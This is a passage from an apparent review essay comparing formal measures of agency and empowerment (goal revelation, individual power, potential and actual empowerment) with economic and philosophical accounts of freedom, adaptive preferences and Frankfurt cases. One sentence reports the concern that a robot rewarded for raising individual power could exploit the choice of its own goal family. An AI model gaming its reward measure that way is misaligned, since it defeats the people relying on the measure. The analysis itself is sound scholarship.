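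Heitzig and Potham prove that if a person makes one choice without error and the goals are the possible outcomes, individual power at ζ = 1 is at least as high as potential empowerment. It can be lower when the person makes mistakes. Suppose a person chooses from a menu with a preference strength of 3, so they are about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular alternative. Potential empowerment rises with every added option, but individual power with ζ = 2 peaks at about 19 options and then falls, because a longer menu makes it too likely that the person will pick something they didn't want. With 19 options, they pick the one they want only 53% of the time, so individual power still puts considerable weight on variety.

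### From attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to potential empowerment through goal revelation, the number of bits that an agent's trajectory carries about which goal it was pursuing. If G is the goal and ξ is the trajectory, meaning the sequence of states that follows,

Rev(s) = I(G; ξ | s) = H(G | s) − H(G | ξ, s).

Suppose half the customers at a drinks machine want coffee and half want tea. They always press the button for the drink they want, but one time in ten the machine pours nothing. Before the machine responds, an observer who can't see the buttons has 1 bit of uncertainty about what the customer wants. Seeing the drink removes this uncertainty, but the full bit remains when the cup is empty. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 0.1 bits, and goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

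The main theorem puts four quantities in order:

floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to trajectory ≤ potential empowerment.

We can find a lower bound on goal revelation by supposing that the observer guesses the customer's goal from the drink in the cup. The guess is right at least as often as customers get what they want. By Fano's inequality, if a guess among N goals is wrong with probability e, the observer's remaining uncertainty is at most h(e) + e log2(N − 1), where h(e) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities e and 1 − e. With two goals and an error rate of 0.1, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.47 bits, so goal revelation is at least 0.53 bits.

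The true figure is higher here because an empty cup shows the observer that something has gone wrong. The badly wired machine pours the wrong drink one time in ten. The observer can't tell this failure from a success, so goal revelation equals the floor, 0.53 bits.

In general, the observer's error rate is at most 1 − 2^I / N, where I is individual power. The floor therefore rises with individual power, reaching log2 N when every goal is certain to succeed. This is the most information that N equally likely goals can provide. This part of the theorem requires that the goals be equally likely and that no trajectory satisfy more than one of them.

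Goal revelation cannot exceed the directed information because a goal affects the world only through the agent's actions. A wish for coffee makes no difference to the cup unless it makes a difference to the button. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that

I(A → ξ | s) = Rev(s) + I(A → ξ | G, s).

The last term is the influence that the goal doesn't explain, such as the effect of a customer's slips and whims. It is never negative, so goal revelation is at most the total.

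The directed information cannot exceed potential empowerment, for the same reason that actual empowerment cannot. At the machine that sometimes pours nothing, the directed information and potential empowerment are both 0.9 bits.

### Holding the goal fixed produces the zero

The equation explains the cheese-loving agent's score. An agent with a fixed rule for pursuing each goal is deterministic once its goal is known, so I(A → ξ | G, s) is zero and all the directed information is goal revelation. It scores zero if the researcher holds its goal fixed, but can score high if the goal varies.

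The maze shows how the two terms change as an agent becomes more determined. Suppose the agent has read the sign and is equally likely to want cheese, the shock or another look at the sign. The outcome it wants has utility 1, the others have utility 0, and it chooses with preference strength b as before.

| Preference strength, b | Gets what it wants | Goal revelation | Influence once the goal is known | Total |
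|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 | 1.585 bits | 1.585 bits |
| 1 | 58% | 0.178 bits | 1.407 bits | 1.585 bits |
| 3 | 91% | 1.056 bits | 0.529 bits | 1.585 bits |
| No errors | 100% | 1.585 bits | 0 | 1.585 bits |

The agent's influence given a known goal falls as its preferences get stronger, just as actual empowerment did. Goal revelation rises by the same amount, so the total stays the same. An agent that is indifferent to its goal has zero goal revelation and behaves like the die-rolling machine, which had the highest actual empowerment in the maze.

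Unlike potential and actual empowerment, goal revelation distinguishes the footballer in front of an open goal from the robot that shoots no matter what. If each of the eight places the ball could go is equally likely to be the aim, the footballer's shot reveals 3 bits about the aim, because they send the ball wherever they want it. The robot's shot reveals nothing about the aim, because it would shoot whatever the aim was.

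A defender of actual empowerment could object that the cheese-loving agent never wants anything but cheese, so its 1.585 bits describe an imaginary group of agents. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues accept part of this, since they describe goal revelation as a property of the whole set of goal-directed behaviours and not of any single run. A researcher can test other goals directly if the program takes its goal as an input. If the preference is built in, the researcher needs a model of how the agent would behave with a different one, and the score is only as accurate as that model. The objection also applies to potential empowerment, which counts actions that the agent would never choose.

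### The maze with three goals

Before the agent has read the sign, it cannot pursue all three goals equally well. If it wants a sign, it goes to the cue and is certain to see one. If it wants cheese or a shock, it has to enter an arm, where each is equally likely. An observer who sees the agent find a sign knows its goal, but in the two-thirds of runs where it finds cheese or a shock, the observer still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the goal. Goal revelation is therefore log2 3 − 2/3, or 0.918 bits.

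The table gives the scores for the next move at each stage, without any reduction for delay.

| Stage | Individual power, ζ = 2 | Goal revelation | Potential empowerment | Actual empowerment of the cheese-loving agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.585 bits | 0.918 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| At the cue, having read the sign | 1.585 bits | 1.585 bits | 1.585 bits | 0 |
| In the arm with the cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

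At the start, goal revelation is slightly below potential empowerment because the agent goes to the cue for only one goal in three, and it would have to go there half the time to reach the maximum.

The 0.918 bits also depend on the agent heading straight for its goal. Wilson and colleagues' agent goes to the cue first to get information. If it did this whatever its goal was, its first move would reveal nothing about that goal, and its second would reveal the full 1.585 bits.

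Ruiz-Serra and colleagues identify two reasons why a trajectory might not reveal a goal. Different goals may lead to the same behaviour, which they call aliasing, or different behaviours may have indistinguishable results, which they call ambiguity. Either can account for the missing two-thirds of a bit at the start of the maze. If the agent goes left whether it wants cheese or a shock, the cause is aliasing. If it goes left for cheese and right for a shock, the cause is ambiguity, because the arms look the same on average. When a hundred goals lead to only two behaviours, a trajectory can reveal at most 1 bit about the goal.

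Once the agent has read the sign, the first three measures in the table agree because every distinguishable outcome is also one of the goals. Varying the goals therefore gives the same answer as ignoring preferences. The measures differ when an agent can influence things that no goal concerns. For example, the person at the board of useless switches has 9 bits of potential empowerment but no goal revelation.

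### Revealing a goal without attaining it

An agent can have high goal revelation without getting what it wants. Suppose an engineer swaps the wires in the machine that pours nothing one time in ten, so that the "coffee" button pours tea and the "tea" button pours coffee. Customers who haven't noticed still press the button labelled with the drink they want.

| Wiring | Goal revelation | Customers who get the drink they want | Floor set by individual power |
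|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9 bits | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Swapped | 0.9 bits | None | 0 |

An observer who knows about the wiring can still work out what the customer wanted, because tea in the cup now means that they wanted coffee. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that when goals are equally likely, rearranging which goal leads to which outcome never changes goal revelation, even if it reduces every capability to zero. Goal revelation alone therefore guarantees nothing about whether an agent can attain its goals.

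Ji and colleagues' effective empowerment has the same mathematical form as goal revelation, with skills in place of goals. Rearranging which skill leads to which result is not a problem for effective empowerment, because a skill has no intended result. If the skills that lead to the north and south valleys are swapped, the hiker still has one skill for each valley. Rearrangement is a problem for goal revelation, because it does not measure whether the agent achieved the result its goal specifies.

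Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that earlier researchers found a similar problem with devices that help people control a computer. Randomly shuffling the keys doesn't change how much information passes from the user's commands to the next state. Those researchers relied on users giving more erratic commands when the keys made no sense. A measure based on capability falls when the keys are shuffled, whether or not the commands become more erratic.

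Whether this is a flaw depends on what the measure is for. Customers at the swapped machine have lost the power to get their drink until they discover the swap, so goal revelation is a bad measure of power. It is less clear that they have lost any agency, because they still press the button that makes sense given what they want and believe. Wilson and colleagues require an agent's decisions to follow from its understanding of the world, and they say that having an understanding matters more than whether it is correct. By that standard, customers at both machines are equally agents.

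### Agreement in random environments

The swapped machine and the board of switches are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also tested how closely the measures agree in ordinary ones. They generated 1,000 environments, each with 50 states. In every state, a simulated person had eight actions, each leading to one of five outcomes with randomly chosen probabilities. Each outcome was also a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve the current goal.

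The ordering in the theorem held in all 50,000 states. On average, potential empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the floor was 0.274 bits. With five equally likely goals, goal revelation could have been at most 2.32 bits. Ambiguity accounted for 1.69 bits of the shortfall, and aliasing for only 0.14.

An assistant guided by one of these measures would look for the state with the highest score. The state with the most potential empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of environments. The state with the most goal revelation also had the highest floor, and so the most individual power, in 41.8% of them.

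The researchers compare this to a coin flip, but a random choice among 50 states would pick the same state only 2% of the time. Disagreements were also usually small. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

The measures agreed less in larger environments. The average rank correlation between potential empowerment and goal revelation was 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions, and 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. The researchers acknowledge that the simulation favours agreement, because every outcome is a goal and nobody has swapped the wires. It shows that the measures are often similar when everything an agent can affect is something it might want, but not how often that condition holds in real environments.

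### Readiness for unknown rewards in people

In *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025) tested a measure of this kind on people. They propose that people feel in control to the extent that they are ready to collect rewards nobody has announced yet.

The measure takes the highest probability with which the person can reach each place in a single action. It adjusts these probabilities using a parameter, ℓ, which sets how much certainty matters, and combines the results for all the places. Values of ℓ above 1 favour places the person can reach for certain, while values below 1 favour having many places the person might reach.

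The researchers built a game with 12 virtual rooms, each a three-by-three grid. The rooms differed in how many actions they offered and how predictable those actions were. A gold coin appeared at random in one of the outer squares, and an action might not reach it. In each of 132 trials, participants saw two rooms and chose the one they would prefer for collecting gold. They knew the experimenter would then pick the best action available.

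A choice between two rooms illustrates the effect of ℓ. In the predictable room, each of two actions leads to a known square. In the unpredictable room, each of two actions leads to one of two squares at random, and the actions have no square in common. The chance of getting the coin is 2 in 8 in both rooms. The coin is twice as likely to be within reach in the unpredictable room, but the best action then succeeds only half the time. Participants prefer the predictable room if their ℓ is above 1 and the unpredictable room if it is below 1.

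The measure best explained the choices of 50 of the 71 participants, with an accuracy of over 80%. A simple count of actions best explained the choices of 17 people, and a model with a separate value for each room best explained those of the other four. Among the 50, about two-thirds had an ℓ below 1 and one-third had an ℓ above 1. None had an ℓ of exactly 1, which corresponds to collecting as much gold as possible on average.

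The parameter ℓ plays a similar role to Heitzig and Potham's ζ, but their requirement to favor reliability conflicts with what most of these 50 people chose. A participant with ℓ below 1 would rather have the two coin tosses than the two certain outcomes. This is a reason not to treat the requirement as part of the ordinary idea of control, though an AI system might still have good reason to protect people's reliable options even if people enjoy a gamble.

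Participants also answered questionnaires about how much control they felt over events in their lives and how well they tolerated uncertainty. One pattern, which accounted for 11% of the variation in the answers, correlated with the logarithm of ℓ at 0.45. People who saw events as the result of their own actions tended to have a lower ℓ, though Modirshanechi and colleagues say they need more data to examine the link. A preprint, *An integrative framework for the human sense of control*, describes a measure with the same components that predicted preferences in two experiments, in which people prepared either to seek rewards or to avoid punishments.

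The results are good evidence that people care about being able to achieve goals they don't yet have. They are weaker evidence about the feeling of control, because participants chose rooms for a task and didn't report how in control they felt. The experimenters also chose the possible goals and made them equally likely.

### Who chooses the goals

Outside an experiment, someone has to draw up the list of goals, and how they divide it can change the score. Individual power can change when one goal is split into several nearly identical ones, whereas potential empowerment stays the same when one action is listed under 99 names.

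Suppose the family contains only two goals, coffee and tea. A working machine then gives a customer 1 bit of individual power, and a machine that has run out of tea gives zero. Now suppose coffee is divided into 99 goals by the direction of the cup's handle, and the customer can turn the cup. The working machine then gives log2 100, or 6.64 bits, and running out of tea reduces the customer's power by only 0.01 bits. An assistant trying to preserve that power would have little reason to order more tea.

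Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals may come in many more variations than others, which could distort the measure or let someone manipulate it. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. However, this also turns the positions of the useless switches into goals, which brings back the problem that a list of human goals was supposed to solve. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot rewarded for increasing individual power could exploit the choice of its own goal family.

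Goal revelation also needs a prior, which assigns a probability to each goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say this prior belongs to whoever is trying to infer the goal. It may represent an observer's ignorance about one person's goal or the actual frequency of goals in a population.

As a result, the score partly measures how much the observer already knows. Suppose an observer watching the maze agent at the cue is 98% sure that it wants cheese and assigns 1% each to the shock and the sign. If the agent always gets what it wants, goal revelation is 0.16 bits for this observer, 1.585 bits for one who considers the three goals equally likely, and zero for one who is certain about the cheese, although the agent and the maze are the same in all three cases.

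Individual power doesn't use a prior, but Heitzig and Potham suggest a version that does. It replaces the sum over goals with an average, weighted by how likely the person is to have each goal, and the system updates these weights as it learns about the person. If an agent is certain to get whatever it wants, the average is 1, whether the weights cover three goals or only cheese. The score is then log2 1, or zero bits. This is the highest value this version can take, so a score of zero would now mean complete success for the cheese-loving agent at the cue.

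## Counting and weighing options in the economics of freedom

Economists and philosophers have long debated whether a measure of human freedom should count a person's options or weigh them by what the person wants. They usually describe a situation as a menu, a set of options from which the person picks one, and ask which of two menus offers more freedom.

Gekker and Piggins (2009), in *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*, compare a menu that has only steak with one that has monkfish, lamb, risotto and salad. A diner who likes steak best will enjoy the steak-only menu more, even though it gives them no choice and the other menu gives them four options.

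Comparing menus covers only part of freedom. In *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, Foster (2010) follows the economist Amartya Sen in separating the opportunities people have from the process by which choices are made. If an official assigns a graduate to the career she would have picked anyway, she gets what she wants without having chosen it. Economists who rank menus leave out such cases by assuming that the person does the choosing.

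### Three axioms that force a count

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking menus by the freedom they offer:

- No choice: all menus with a single option offer equal freedom. A machine that pours only coffee ties with one that pours only salt water.
- Monotonicity: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
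- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they compare, and neither does removing an option they share.

They proved that only one consistent ranking satisfies all three, which is "simply counting the number of available options".

Menus of drinks illustrate the proof. A menu of only coffee ties with a menu of only tea, because neither offers a choice. Adding cocoa to both preserves the tie, so coffee and cocoa tie with tea and cocoa. Similarly, cocoa alone ties with juice alone, and adding tea to both shows that tea and cocoa tie with tea and juice. Coffee and cocoa therefore tie with tea and juice, although these menus have no drink in common. More swaps of this kind show that any two menus of the same length tie.

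By monotonicity, coffee and tea together offer more freedom than tea alone. Adding cocoa to both menus preserves this ranking, so coffee, tea and cocoa offer more freedom than tea and cocoa. Since all menus of the same length rank equally, every menu of three drinks ranks above every menu of two. Repeating the step for larger menus shows that the longer menu always offers more freedom.

Potential empowerment gives the same ranking in a deterministic world, because it rises with the number of distinguishable outcomes. Anyone who accepts the three axioms for outcomes must therefore rank deterministic situations in the same order as potential empowerment does. The theorem does not determine how large the differences between situations are. Going from two options to four doubles the count but adds 1 bit of empowerment, and both scales fit the axioms.

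The axioms also assume that people get the option they choose. The drinks machine that offers three drinks but makes errors 15% of the time ranks above the reliable two-drink machine by number of drinks, but has lower potential empowerment. Even monotonicity becomes doubtful when people lack control. Gekker and Piggins imagine a diner who has never eaten monkfish and whose dish will be picked at random, with unknown probabilities. If this diner dislikes uncertainty, adding monkfish makes the menu worse.

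Foster weakens the axioms to find out which matters most. If a second option must never reduce freedom but need not increase it, the only additional ranking allowed is one in which all menus tie. If independence also covers only adding options and not removing them, a ranking can depend on the number of options up to some limit, such as three, and treat all longer menus as equal. None of these rankings depends on the quality of the options. Foster concludes that the no-choice axiom is the main source of the result, because it treats every option as equally good from the start.

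### Options that nobody would value

Sen attacked the theorem on this point, and also rejected monotonicity. In Foster's example, based on Sen's work, one menu offers "great", "terrific" and "wonderful", and another offers "bad", "awful" and "dismal". Everyone prefers any option on the first menu to any on the second, but counting options ranks the menus equally. Sen objects that options nobody would value add little freedom, however many there are. The board of useless switches raises the same problem for potential empowerment, because none of its 512 histories gets the person into a room.

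Preferences can also matter when two people have identical resources. *Concepts and Measures of Agency* (Alkire, 2008), a review of ways to put Sen's account of agency into practice, describes two people who own the same land and tools. One loves farming, while the other would rather play the guitar in the city but stays because of ageing parents. A measure based on what they own gives them equal agency, although only one of them can pursue the working life they want.

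Pattanaik and Xu wanted to capture the value of having a choice for its own sake. This makes their axioms easier to understand, but it doesn't explain why a choice between two dismal options should be worth as much as a choice between two good ones. Foster suggests that the theorem is most convincing when nobody knows how good the options are, because then there is little else to do but count them. Once we know what a person prefers, we need a reason to count the options without considering those preferences.

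### Ranking a menu by its best option

At the opposite extreme, the value of a menu A is the value of the best thing on it:

V(A) = max over a in A of u(a),

where u(a) is the utility of option a. This is the standard approach in economics. It favours the steak-only menu, and it makes every option other than the best one worthless. Foster's example is Jill, a graduate whose favourite career is civil engineering. By this standard, she is as well off when engineering is the only career open to her as when she can choose engineering from many others.

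Options that an agent is certain not to take likewise add nothing to its actual empowerment, but actual empowerment is zero for an agent that is certain to get its favourite outcome. The best-option ranking, like POWER with a single reward function, gives that agent the highest possible score, because it measures how good the outcome is and not how much it varies with the agent's actions.

Some economists combine the quality and quantity of options. Foster describes rankings that compare menus by their best options and break ties by the number of options, or compare the number first and break ties by the best options. Sen suggested that one menu offers at least as much freedom as another if each option on the other menu can be paired with a different option on the first that is at least as good. For a diner who ranks steak first and then lamb, risotto and salad, a menu of steak and lamb offers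 more freedom than one of risotto and salad. But the rule cannot rank a menu of only steak against one of lamb, risotto and salad. When there are five options and the person is never indifferent between them, Sen's rule leaves about 15% of comparisons undecided.

Foster objects that such compromises look arbitrary without an account of why unchosen options matter. If Jill will certainly choose engineering, it is unclear what she gains from being able to teach.

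### Preference for flexibility

One reason to value having more options is that people may not know what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who choose a menu now and an option from it later. They might always consider a menu at least as good as any part of it, and also prefer a menu of coffee and tea to a menu of either drink alone. Ranking menus by their best option cannot produce this preference, because a menu with only the better drink would rank as high as the menu with both.

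Kreps proved that such choices can still make sense. The proof also needs a consistency condition, which is that an option that adds nothing to a menu still adds nothing when the menu grows. The person then behaves as if they were uncertain about their future tastes and expected to pick the best option once they knew them. With a probability p(s) for each possible taste s, we can write the value of a menu as

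V(A) = Σ over s of p(s) × max over a in A of uₛ(a).

Suppose a customer will want either coffee or tea tomorrow. Getting the drink they want is worth 1, and getting the other is worth 0.

| Chance of wanting coffee | Coffee only | Coffee and tea | Value that tea adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As the customer becomes more certain of wanting coffee, tea loses its value, but the value of the full menu stays at 1. A strong preference therefore makes the alternatives less valuable without making the person's situation worse.

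The words "as if" matter because someone who ranked menus by counting their options would also satisfy Kreps's conditions, even if they knew their tastes perfectly and simply liked having choices. The theorem shows only that uncertainty about future tastes could explain such rankings.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proposed this formula as a measure of freedom in 1995, arguing that freedom "must be grounded in a multiplicity of preferences". In *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006), Arrow still mildly supported the idea. The average reward J in Ji and colleagues' work has the same form, with reward functions in place of tastes.

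Foster illustrates Arrow's measure with Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films who is equally likely to want dancing or fights on a given night.

| Film | Utility on a dance night | Utility on a fight night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly dancing | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| Balanced | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly fights | −3 | 3 | 0 |

Each film on its own is worth 0. The dance film and the fight film together are worth 4, the average of 5 and 3, because Kamala can match the film to her mood. Adding the balanced film leaves the value at 4, since she would never choose it.

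The balanced film is useful when one of the others is missing. Adding it to the dance film alone raises the value of Kamala's options from 0 to 2.5, and adding it to the fight film alone raises their value from 0 to 1.5. The dance film and the fight film therefore tie on their own, but not when the balanced film is also available. This violates Pattanaik and Xu's independence axiom. The violation is reasonable, because the value of an option often depends on what else is available.

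When nothing is known about a person's tastes, ranking menus by expected value gives the same order as counting their options. Suppose there are three drinks, every strict ranking of them is equally likely, and a person's favourite is worth 3, their next choice 2 and their least favourite 1. If the person chooses the drink they like best from the menu, any one drink is worth 2 on average, any two are worth 2.67, and all three are worth 3.

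Foster's own measure needs no probabilities. It counts every option, on or off the menu, that the menu can match or beat whatever the person's taste turns out to be. This gives the best-option ranking if only one taste is possible, and Pattanaik and Xu's count if every taste is possible. The choice between counting and weighing options therefore depends largely on how much we think we know about what the person might want.

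### Reasonable preferences

Arrow's measure requires someone to choose a list of possible tastes. *On Preference and Freedom* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1998) uses the preferences a reasonable person might have. *Evaluating choice* (Jones and Sugden, 1982) suggested an earlier version of this idea, eight years before the counting theorem.

A simple rule of this kind counts only the options that a reasonable person might pick from the menu. Coffee, tea and salt water would count as two options. The rule meets Sen's objection without tying freedom to one person's tastes. It ranks the four-dish menu above the steak-only menu, even for the steak lover, because other reasonable people might choose any of the four dishes. However, it still counts trivially different options separately, such as cups in 1,024 colours, if a reasonable person might pick any of them.

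The larger difficulty is defining a reasonable preference. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) reviews proposals that count a preference as reasonable if it meets an objective standard, if the person may hold it in future, or if it is common in the person's social group. None of these definitions is generally accepted. The philosopher Constanze Binder instead derives reasonable preferences from the person's own values, by ranking the options according to each value. This avoids imposing other people's standards, but people may not know their own values in that much detail, and outsiders are even less likely to.

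### Becoming freer by wanting less

Using a person's current preferences to measure freedom would be simpler, but the philosopher Isaiah Berlin raised the classic objection to this. If freedom is the absence of obstacles to what someone wants, as Berlin himself had once defined it, a slave who stops wanting anything the master forbids becomes free, although the master's power is unchanged.

Costella gives a less extreme example. Bob can become a doctor or a farmer and would prefer to be a doctor. A new government closes the medical schools, and Bob eventually comes to prefer farming. One version of the best-option ranking scores a menu by how many options its best option equals or beats. Bob's score falls from 2 to 1 when the schools close, because he still ranks farming below medicine. Once he prefers farming, his score returns to 2, even though the schools remain closed.

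Arrow's measure has the same problem if the probabilities come from the person's own tastes. In the table for the coffee drinker, the value of the coffee-only menu rises from 0.60 to 1 as the customer stops wanting tea, even though the menu hasn't changed. The version of individual power that weights goals by how likely the person is to have them can rise in the same way.

If freedom depended on how well a person's situation matched their wishes, people could also lose freedom by coming to want more, which is just as troubling. Alkire quotes Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and described how, after he learned to read, the thought of freedom was always there to "torment me with a sense of my wretched condition". By this measure, learning to read would have made him less free.

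The philosopher Jon Elster called preferences like Bob's adaptive, and compared them to the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. On Costella's account of Elster's view, the change happens unconsciously, and the person would still choose the original option if it became available. One possible test is therefore to reopen the medical schools and see whether Bob applies. If he does, his preference for farming was a response to the ban. The test is less useful if his tastes have changed for good.

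| Measure | Can the score rise because a person wants less? |
|---|---|
| Counting options, or potential empowerment | No, because preferences play no part |
| Best option by present preferences | Yes |
| Average over possible future tastes | Yes, if the person's own tastes set the probabilities |
| Options a reasonable person might choose | No, unless people's adapted tastes set the standard |
| Empowerment restricted to outcomes the agent cares about | No, but losing an option it has stopped caring about no longer lowers the score |
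| Actual empowerment | Yes, if the person becomes more indifferent |

A slave who wants only what the master allows, and always does it, has zero actual empowerment. This kind of contentment therefore does not raise the score, but indifference can, as it did for the maze agent at the cue.

Some people, such as the Stoics and Buddhists Costella mentions, regard getting rid of desires as a liberation. But most philosophers who write about freedom agree with Ian Carter that calling this state freedom "risks masking important forms of oppression". The Stoic may have gained peace of mind, which is valuable, but a measure of freedom that rose whenever people gave up hope would make oppression look like an improvement.

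Costella argues that present preferences can still be useful if the measure includes some options the person rejects. Rejecting an option can express who someone is if the person sees something good in it. An option therefore counts if the person can compare it with their favourite, is not indifferent between the two, and does not think it worse in every respect. Medicine counts for Bob because it still appeals to some of his concerns even after he comes to prefer farming, but being beaten to death doesn't count because it serves nothing he cares about. He therefore has two options before the ban and one after it, whichever preferences we use.

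This works only if adaptation leaves some of a person's concerns unchanged, which Costella finds is true on the main philosophical accounts of adaptive preferences. The measure can miss deeper changes, as in Costella's example of a woman in a conservative society who has come to think a miniskirt worse than a long dress in every respect. Being allowed to wear a miniskirt might make her freer, but the measure would not show an increase in her freedom.

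### Preferences that deserve no weight

A more direct reply is to disregard some preferences. Sen argued that an account of a person's agency need not include everything that appeals to them, because their aims need careful assessment. In Alkire's summary, agency concerns aims that people "value and have reason to value". On this view, the slave's contentment does not count in favour of slavery, because it gives the slave no good reason to value being owned.

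The reply works only if someone can judge which aims a person has reason to value, and those in power may judge badly. The government that closed the medical schools might claim that Bob has no good reason to want to be a doctor. Alkire also points out that Sen's account assumes rational agents, so it needs to be extended to cover young children and people whose reasoning is severely impaired.

Disregarding bad aims is easier to defend in a measure of valuable freedom than in a measure of agency. Alkire notes that if agency includes only aims worth having, the concept can't be used to analyse oppression, cruelty or theft. A burglar who studies a house, waits for the owners to leave and opens the safe has no good reason to value the result. But the burglar's beliefs and desires explain every step, as Wilson and colleagues' definition of agency requires.

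## Agency when only one option is acceptable

If a burglar's beliefs and desires explain every step the burglar takes, they may also leave only one step that the burglar could have taken. Similarly, the cheese-loving maze agent scores zero because it always makes its single best move. Philosophers have long asked whether such a choice still belongs to the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle seems to have recognised, but not settled, the question of whether a person's beliefs, desires and character fully determine what they choose.

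Most of the later debate is about moral responsibility, which is different from agency. A toddler, for example, can act without being to blame. But people are directly responsible only for what they do as agents, so someone who is directly responsible for an action they could not have avoided acted as an agent without having an alternative. An agent without alternatives isn't necessarily responsible, since an excuse may remove blame without removing agency.

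### What "could have done otherwise" means

In 1912, the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that when two things did not happen, we often say that one was possible and the other was not. Moore neither walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning nor ran two miles in five, but he could have done the first and not the second. He suggested that "I could have" often means "I would have, if I had chosen to". Philosophers call this the conditional analysis of ability. On this analysis, a person can have alternatives even if earlier events caused their choice, because the analysis concerns only what would have followed from a different choice.

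Potential empowerment depends on conditionals of the same kind, because it includes what would happen if the agent took actions it will never choose. In Moore's sense, the maze agent could walk into the shock, no matter how strongly it prefers cheese.

The two ideas differ in the case of the jammed drinks machine. A customer who pressed "tea" would have pressed "coffee" if they had chosen to, so they could have acted otherwise, but they would still have got tea. Potential empowerment is zero because it counts different outcomes, not different actions. Moore used "fatalism" to mean the belief that the result will be the same whatever we choose, and insisted that it does not follow from the view that everything has a cause. Fatalism is true of what the agent will observe when potential empowerment is zero, but if only actual empowerment is zero, the agent's choice may still make a great difference.

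Moore also noted that we sometimes call an event possible because nobody can be certain it won't happen. Actual empowerment is closer to this sense of possibility, since it requires some uncertainty about what the agent will do. But tea is still available to a customer even if a friend is certain the customer will order coffee.

### People who cannot choose the alternative

The standard objection to Moore's analysis is that a person may be unable to make the other choice. In *Human Freedom and the Self*, Chisholm (1964) imagined a murderer who would not have shot if he had chosen not to shoot, but who could not have chosen not to shoot. Chisholm concluded that the murderer could not have done otherwise, even though Moore's conditional is true of him. To get from "he would have, if he had chosen" to "he could have", we also need "he could have chosen".

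Keith Lehrer gave a more ordinary example. Someone is offered a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls, but has a pathological aversion to the red ones, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. The person would take a red one if they chose to, but they cannot bring themselves to choose it.

Potential empowerment has the same weakness. It counts the red sweet as one of the person's options, because their hand could pick it up. It also counts all eight of the robot footballer's targets, although the robot's program would never select seven of them. Moore anticipated part of the difficulty, and replied that we would often have chosen differently if we had chosen to make that choice. But this raises the same question of whether we could have made the earlier choice differently.

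Some philosophers have tried to repair the analysis by treating abilities as dispositions, like wood's disposition to burn. Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, quotes Michael Fara's definition, on which an agent has the ability to do something in certain circumstances if and only if they are disposed to do it when they try to in those circumstances. A disposition can exist without showing. Wood in a vacuum chamber is still disposed to burn when heated, though it won't burn there. Fara calls such a disposition "masked".

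Whittle objects that this conflates two kinds of ability. Sally can sing, but freezes whenever her aunt is in the room. She has what Whittle calls the global ability to sing, because she succeeds in a good range of situations, but not the local ability to sing with her aunt present. In Whittle's other example, Ben, an excellent swimmer, watches a child drown while he is tied to a chair. His global ability to swim does not make him responsible for the death, because his responsibility depends on whether he could swim while tied up.

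Fara's definition also leaves Lehrer's example unsolved, because it covers what happens when someone tries, and the person with the aversion can't bring themselves to try. Kadri Vihvelin's account, also dispositional, is more promising because it treats the ability to choose for reasons as a further set of dispositions. We can ask whether the person would take a red sweet if they were starving, or if it contained a medicine they needed. If they still couldn't, they lack an ability that most people have. The maze agent, by contrast, goes left whenever the sign points left.

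Testing a disposition therefore means changing the circumstances. Whittle quotes Daniel Dennett and Christopher Taylor as saying that "looking at similar cases is in fact diagnostic", whereas looking repeatedly at exactly the same case is not. If an agent is consistent, its actual empowerment is calculated only from repetitions of the same case, which are uninformative about its dispositions.

### Frankfurt's hidden intervener

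The debate so far rests on the assumption that having alternatives matters. Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) rejects this assumption, arguing against the principle that a person is responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people invoke this principle whenever they say "I had no choice".

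Frankfurt began with cases in which Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he is not responsible for the action. If he instead acts on his original decision, he seems just as responsible as he would have been without the threat, even though the threat would have been enough to move him if he had decided differently. Frankfurt concluded that coercion excuses people when it explains what they did, and not simply because it removes their alternatives.

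A critic could reply that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to interfere. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and steps in only if Jones is going to decide on something else. Black might use hypnosis or a potion, or manipulate Jones's brain directly. We can set out the argument in five steps:

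1. Black's readiness to intervene ensures that Jones cannot avoid the action.
2. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.
3. Everything therefore happens just as it would have if Black had not been there.
4. If a fact plays no part in explaining why someone acted, it does not affect their responsibility for the action.
5. Jones would have been responsible if Black had not been there, so he is responsible now, although he could not have done otherwise.

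Black needs some way of knowing what Jones is about to decide. Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might always twitch before he decides one way and never before he decides the other. Frankfurt added that a machine, or natural forces involving no design, could take Black's place.

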